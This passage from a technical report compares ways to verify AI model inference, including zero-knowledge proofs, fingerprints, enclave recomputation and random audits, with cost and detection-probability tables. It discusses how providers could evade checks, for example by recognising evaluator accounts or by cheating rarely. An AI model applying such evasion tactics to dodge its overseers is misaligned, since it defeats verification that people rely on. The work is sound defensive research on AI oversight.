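Scarcity decides among whatever remains. Proofs use the provider's GPUs, streamed results use the network link, and reruns use the verifier's hardware.

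| Weights | Main worry | When the check must finish | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Cheaper model on many requests | Later | Fingerprints, with reruns of a random sample |
| Open | One altered answer | Before acting | Streamed results on a fast link, a full proof on a slow one |
| Closed | Cheaper model on many requests | Later | Random audits with full proofs or spot checks |
| Closed | One altered answer | Before acting | A full proof of that answer, or attestation if the client trusts whoever runs the machine |

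### Auditing one request in a hundred

Suppose a company buys answers from a closed model and worries that the provider substitutes a cheaper one. The provider answers every request immediately, and the company later demands a full proof for a random 1% of them. FlashProve's overhead is 72 times plain prefill, so proving 1% of requests adds an average of 72% to the prefill computation. For every eight GPUs that process prompts, the provider needs about six more for proofs. Each proof is 18.78 MB, so the company downloads an average of about 0.19 MB of proof data per request.

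If the provider cheats on n requests, all of them escape the draw with probability 0.99ⁿ. The audits therefore catch it with probability

1 − 0.99ⁿ,

which reaches one half at 69 cheated requests and 95% at 299. Other audit rates shift the balance between overhead and the number of bad answers the company receives first:

| Audit rate | Mean overhead | Mean download | Cheated requests for a 50% chance | For a 95% chance |
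|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.72% | 1.9 kB | 6,932 | 29,956 |
| 0.1% | 7.2% | 19 kB | 693 | 2,995 |
| 1% | 72% | 0.19 MB | 69 | 299 |
| 10% | 7.2 times | 1.9 MB | 7 | 29 |

These counts include only the requests on which the provider cheats. If it cheats on one request in ten, a 1% audit needs about 3,000 total requests to have a 95% chance of catching it. A small customer may never send that many, but customers who all check against the same weight commitment can reach that number together by sharing their audit results.

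The arithmetic requires the provider to commit to every response before the draw, as in a spot check. With a full proof of every reply token, a signed record of the prompt and answer is enough, because a false answer has no valid proof.

The provider must also be unable to predict the draw. A customer can easily ensure this by picking from its own past requests. But if the provider learns that some customers never audit, it can cheat them without being caught.

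Finally, every cheated answer that is audited must fail the check, and a refusal to produce the proof must count as a failure. A weaker check requires many more audits. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the provider cheats on 10% of requests and the check catches only 1% of the cheated answers. A 95% chance of detection then takes about 3,000 audits, compared with 29 for a check that never misses.

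As a counterpart to the third condition, honest providers' answers must always pass. With FlashProve, they do so only if the provider serves the integer version of the model. A provider that wants to keep its floating-point server could use FlashProve-Next instead. Song reports that the larger proof of a Qwen3-0.6B answer took 450 seconds of GPU time, compared with about 5.5 seconds to generate the answer. Auditing 1% of such answers would add about 80% to the GPU time, with a mean download of 84 kB. The proofs would still allow small deviations.

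### When one answer does the harm

Suppose the company uses the model to approve software updates, and an attacker wants it to approve one malicious update. Random audits of 1% of answers would miss that approval 99% of the time. The provider would still incur the 72% overhead, and the company would get almost no protection unless the attacker feared a very large penalty.

The same budget protects the company much better if it chooses which answers the provider must prove. If 1% of the answers are approvals, the company can demand a proof of each one and check it before installing anything. The mean overhead is again 72%, but a false approval now has a negligible chance of passing. The provider can safely be told in advance which answers it must prove, because knowing this doesn't help it produce a valid proof of a false answer.

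FlashProve adds a delay of one to four minutes. This matters little to a company that can wait an hour for an update, but a trading program would have to use attestation, or streamed results if the model is open.

This plan leaves the other 99% of requests unprotected, and an attacker may do harm through one of them. The company can randomly audit these requests, but it has to pay for the audits separately.

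### A laptop on a slow link

For an open model, the speed of the user's connection can matter more than the provider's GPUs. A laptop user with a 20 Mb/s connection might send Qwen3-32B a 500-token prompt and get a 500-token answer. Under Merbaum and colleagues' protocol, the server sends 13.3 MB for each prompt token and 13.8 MB for each answer token, or about 13.6 GB in total. They tested the protocol only at 1 Gb/s, but at 20 Mb/s this transfer would take 90 minutes.

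Downloading the whole 8-bit model takes about three and a half hours on the same link. After three such answers, the user would have received more data than the model contains. The laptop would need a connection of about 550 Mb/s to get five verified tokens per second, which is roughly reading speed.

The alternatives send far less:

| What the user receives | Data per checked answer | Transfer at 20 Mb/s | Main extra computation |
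|---|---|---|---|
| All matrix-product results | 13.6 GB | 90 minutes | Little on either side |
| Full proof from Solberg's prover | At most about 141 MB | At most 57 seconds | Provider, 41–50 times plain inference |
| TOPLOC fingerprint | 4.1 kB | Under 0.01 seconds | User, one rerun of the model |

The full-proof figure is for 4,096 tokens, so a proof of this shorter text should be somewhat smaller. Solberg's prover does not hide the weights, but an open model's weights are already public.

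The fingerprint from Ong and colleagues is small enough to attach to every answer, but the user has to run the model to check it. This may be practical because a check processes all the tokens together and reads the weights from disk only once. The times that Merbaum and colleagues report suggest that a check would take about four minutes for a text of this length. A user who asks 100 questions a day could check one of the answers overnight, with a tolerance wide enough to allow for differences between the results of a laptop processor and a data-centre GPU.

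The server could also stream intermediate results only for audited answers. The integer model of Merbaum and colleagues gives the same values every time, so the server could rerun a past request and send the results later. At an audit rate of 1%, the provider's computation would rise by about 1%, and mean traffic would be 136 MB per request. With Solberg's proofs at the same rate, computation would rise by 41–50%, but mean traffic would be at most 1.4 MB per request. Nobody has tested streaming only for audited answers, and each such audit would occupy the user's link for an hour and a half.

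A user worried about a cheaper model being substituted should therefore collect fingerprints and check a few of them. A full proof is better on this link for the occasional important answer.

### An evaluator checking a closed model

An outside evaluator wants to know whether a company is serving the same model the evaluator tested. Pogorelec describes this as the reverse of the client's problem. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report published by the research organization FAR.AI, proving which version of a model is running received considerable attention at the workshop and appears feasible with current methods.

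The evaluator has to check that the test answers and the public service's answers both come from the weights in a single commitment. During testing, it requires proofs for a sample of the answers, so that the company cannot submit a specially prepared model. After release, it sends ordinary requests through the public service and requires proofs against the same commitment. A new version of the weights requires a new commitment and, strictly speaking, new tests.

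For this purpose, the number of audits matters more than the audit rate, because the evaluator does not need to check a fixed share of traffic. The next table shows how many audits are needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one substituted answer. It uses FlashProve's times and file sizes for requests of 1,024 tokens.

| Share of requests that get another model | Audits | GPU time for proofs | Data | Time to check |
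|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 4.5 minutes | 0.5 GB | 8 minutes |
| 1% | 299 | 46 minutes | 5.6 GB | 85 minutes |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 7.7 hours | 56 GB | 14 hours |

These amounts are small for a large company, whether it serves a million requests a day or a billion. But the result depends on the company treating the evaluator like everyone else. If it recognizes the evaluator's account, it can send the evaluator's requests to the tested model and everyone else's to another. Guo and colleagues therefore require auditors to look like normal users and identify themselves only after they have the answer.

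*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from MIRI, a research institute that works on AI risk, proposes that a data centre's operator commit to records of all its computation, from which inspectors would draw a sample. The inspectors could then check real users' requests, and whether a machine was running inference or training. Rerunning a sampled request on a trusted machine inside the facility takes far less computation than producing a zero-knowledge proof, which MIRI treats as a fallback for when the technology matures. But inspectors need physical access, and MIRI adds air gaps, monitoring and several independent trusted machines to prevent evasion and leaks.

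If the benchmark is also secret, showing it to the company would let the company train on the test questions. *Attestable Audits* runs both the model and the benchmark inside secure hardware, so neither side sees the other's data. Its prototype ran typical benchmarks on Llama 3.1. This approach protects testing well if a neutral party owns the machine, but it is weaker for monitoring the company's own servers, since the company could tamper with the hardware.

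A matching weight commitment also doesn't show that the rest of the system is unchanged. A company could serve the tested weights with a different hidden prompt or without the safety filter that the evaluator tested. The commitment can include the hidden prompt, as in Song's design, but a separate filter needs its own check.

### Proving part of a model

Some deployers may want to prove only the most important part of a model. In *DSperse*, Ivanov, Freiberg and colleagues (2025) divide a network into slices and let the developer choose which to prove. They tested LeNet-5, a small image classifier, with two proof systems, EZKL and their own JSTprove. The "five slices" columns give the total for five separate proofs.

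| | EZKL, whole model | EZKL, five slices | JSTprove, whole model | JSTprove, five slices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing the values to prove | 1.6 s | 0.4 s | 0.3 s | 1.5 s |
| Proving | 479 s | 163 s | 9.8 s | 8.9 s |
| Checking | 0.99 s | 0.61 s | 9.6 s | 8.7 s |

Slicing cut EZKL's proving time by 66% and its peak memory during proving by 38%. It made proving with JSTprove only 9% faster, and the longer preparation cancelled that gain. Switching from EZKL to JSTprove saved far more time than slicing did, since JSTprove proves the whole network in a fiftieth of the time EZKL needs.

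The five proofs also establish less than the single one, because Ivanov and colleagues' system does not prove that the output of one slice is the input of the next. They caution against comparing the times directly for this reason. The client needs other evidence that each slice received the previous slice's output, for example from repeated runs or audits.

Leaving slices out saves much more. The last three slices took EZKL only 8.1 seconds, less than 2% of the time for the whole model. But their proofs show only that the final layers processed some input correctly, so the client learns very little about its own image. The proofs would still pass if the provider fed these slices made-up numbers or values computed from another image.

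Partial proofs make sense when the unproved part is public and the client runs it. For example, if a company adds a few secret layers to an open network, the client can compute the open layers, send the result and receive a proof for the secret ones. In LeNet-5, however, the first two slices contain about 91% of the multiplications, so a client who ran them would save little computation by outsourcing the rest.

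The slices also have to be chosen unpredictably if any part could be the target. In NanoZK, where shared commitments link the layers, Wang proves that a partial audit fully protects the audited layers but gives the others no protection. Auditing three random layers out of twelve has a 25% chance of finding one altered layer, and 11 such audits have a 96% chance.

### A cheap check on every request

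Mixed designs apply a light measure to every request and a heavy one to a few. In IMMACULATE, the provider records at most about 1 KB of token choices and related values per token during normal serving, and sends the user a commitment to them. This lowered throughput by 0.3% to 1.0% in tests on four models.

When a request is audited, a secure enclave on an ordinary processor recomputes the answer in 32-bit arithmetic. It measures the distance between the provider's token probabilities and the recomputed ones at each position, and flags the answer if too many positions differ widely. For Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, the distance exceeded 0.1 at 0.017% of positions in honest 16-bit runs, 1.7% with 8-bit arithmetic and 11% with a smaller model. The recomputation takes 400 to 900 times as long as ordinary inference on a GPU.

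Guo and colleagues set the thresholds to keep false alarms below one in 100,000. At this setting, the check flagged at least 42% of answers from a smaller model but only 1.3% to 10.3% of answers computed in 8-bit arithmetic. The researchers propose 3,000 audits a day and accept up to three flagged answers as possible false alarms. If a provider cheats on 10% of requests and the check flags 1% of those, the provider has a 35% chance of exceeding the limit on any one day and would almost certainly exceed it within a month.

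The false alarm rate is the least certain of these figures. Guo and colleagues tested about 1,500 prompts, too few to observe events this rare, so they estimated the rate by fitting a curve to the extreme values.

Whether the design is practical depends on how many requests the provider serves. Three thousand audits take as long as 1.2 to 2.7 million ordinary runs. For a provider with a billion requests a day, they add at most 0.3% to the day's inference time. For one with 100,000 requests a day, they add 12 to 27 times the day's inference time. If the smaller provider can serve an integer model, it would do better with full proofs, since 29 of them give a 95% chance of catching the same cheater.

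IMMACULATE, by Guo and colleagues, does not address cheating that is rare or that uses extra computation to alter an answer. Its check runs in an enclave, so the result is only as trustworthy as the hardware, though the design would also work with a cryptographic proof.

The client can also run a fast check on every answer and demand a proof only when the check fails. The false alarm rate then sets a minimum overhead. If the check rejects 1% of honest answers and a proof takes 72 times the computation of plain inference, proofs add 72% to the provider's computation, the same as randomly auditing 1% of answers. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, they add 7.2%. Unlike random audits, this method checks every answer, so a check that recognizes half of all substitutions will catch a cheating provider within a few requests.

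However, a deviation that passes the fast check never triggers a proof. The same problem arises if a client using *Seal, Then Sample* starts with a sample and demands proofs of all the segments only when it finds something wrong. With five random segments of TinyLlama, and a full check for one request in a hundred, the mean proving time would be about 23% of that for full proofs. But the sample would miss a single bad segment 89% of the time, so the client should also demand all the proofs for some requests chosen at random and for every answer that would have serious consequences.

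### Levels that users can select

At least one service, OpenGradient, already lets developers choose a security level for each request. It runs models on a network of independent machines and offers four modes. The figures below come from the vendor's own undated documentation page, *Inference Verification*.

| Mode | Slowdown claimed by the vendor | Basis for trust | Vendor's recommended use |
|---|---|---|---|
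| ZKML | 1,000–10,000 times | Cryptographic proof, checked at once | Small models with high-impact uses |
| TEE | 2–3 times | Attestation, checked at once | Medium to large models |
| ZK-CRV | 1–2 times | Deposits and a period for challenges | Uses where delay and price matter |
| Vanilla | None | No verification | Generative AI and other large models |

A developer can use different verification modes within one transaction, such as attestation for a language model and a proof for a small classical model. This suits the software update case, where a few answers justify far more verification than the rest.

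OpenGradient's page does not name the models, hardware or baselines behind its figures, so developers should measure the slowdown themselves before relying on them. Independent tests of secure GPUs found throughput losses between 1.5% and 39%, which is less than a factor-of-two slowdown, and FlashProve's overhead is well below the vendor's range for proofs. OpenGradient also gives no soundness error or detection probability for any mode. In the challenge mode, a false answer stands if nobody disputes it in time, so developers using it need to know who checks answers and how often.
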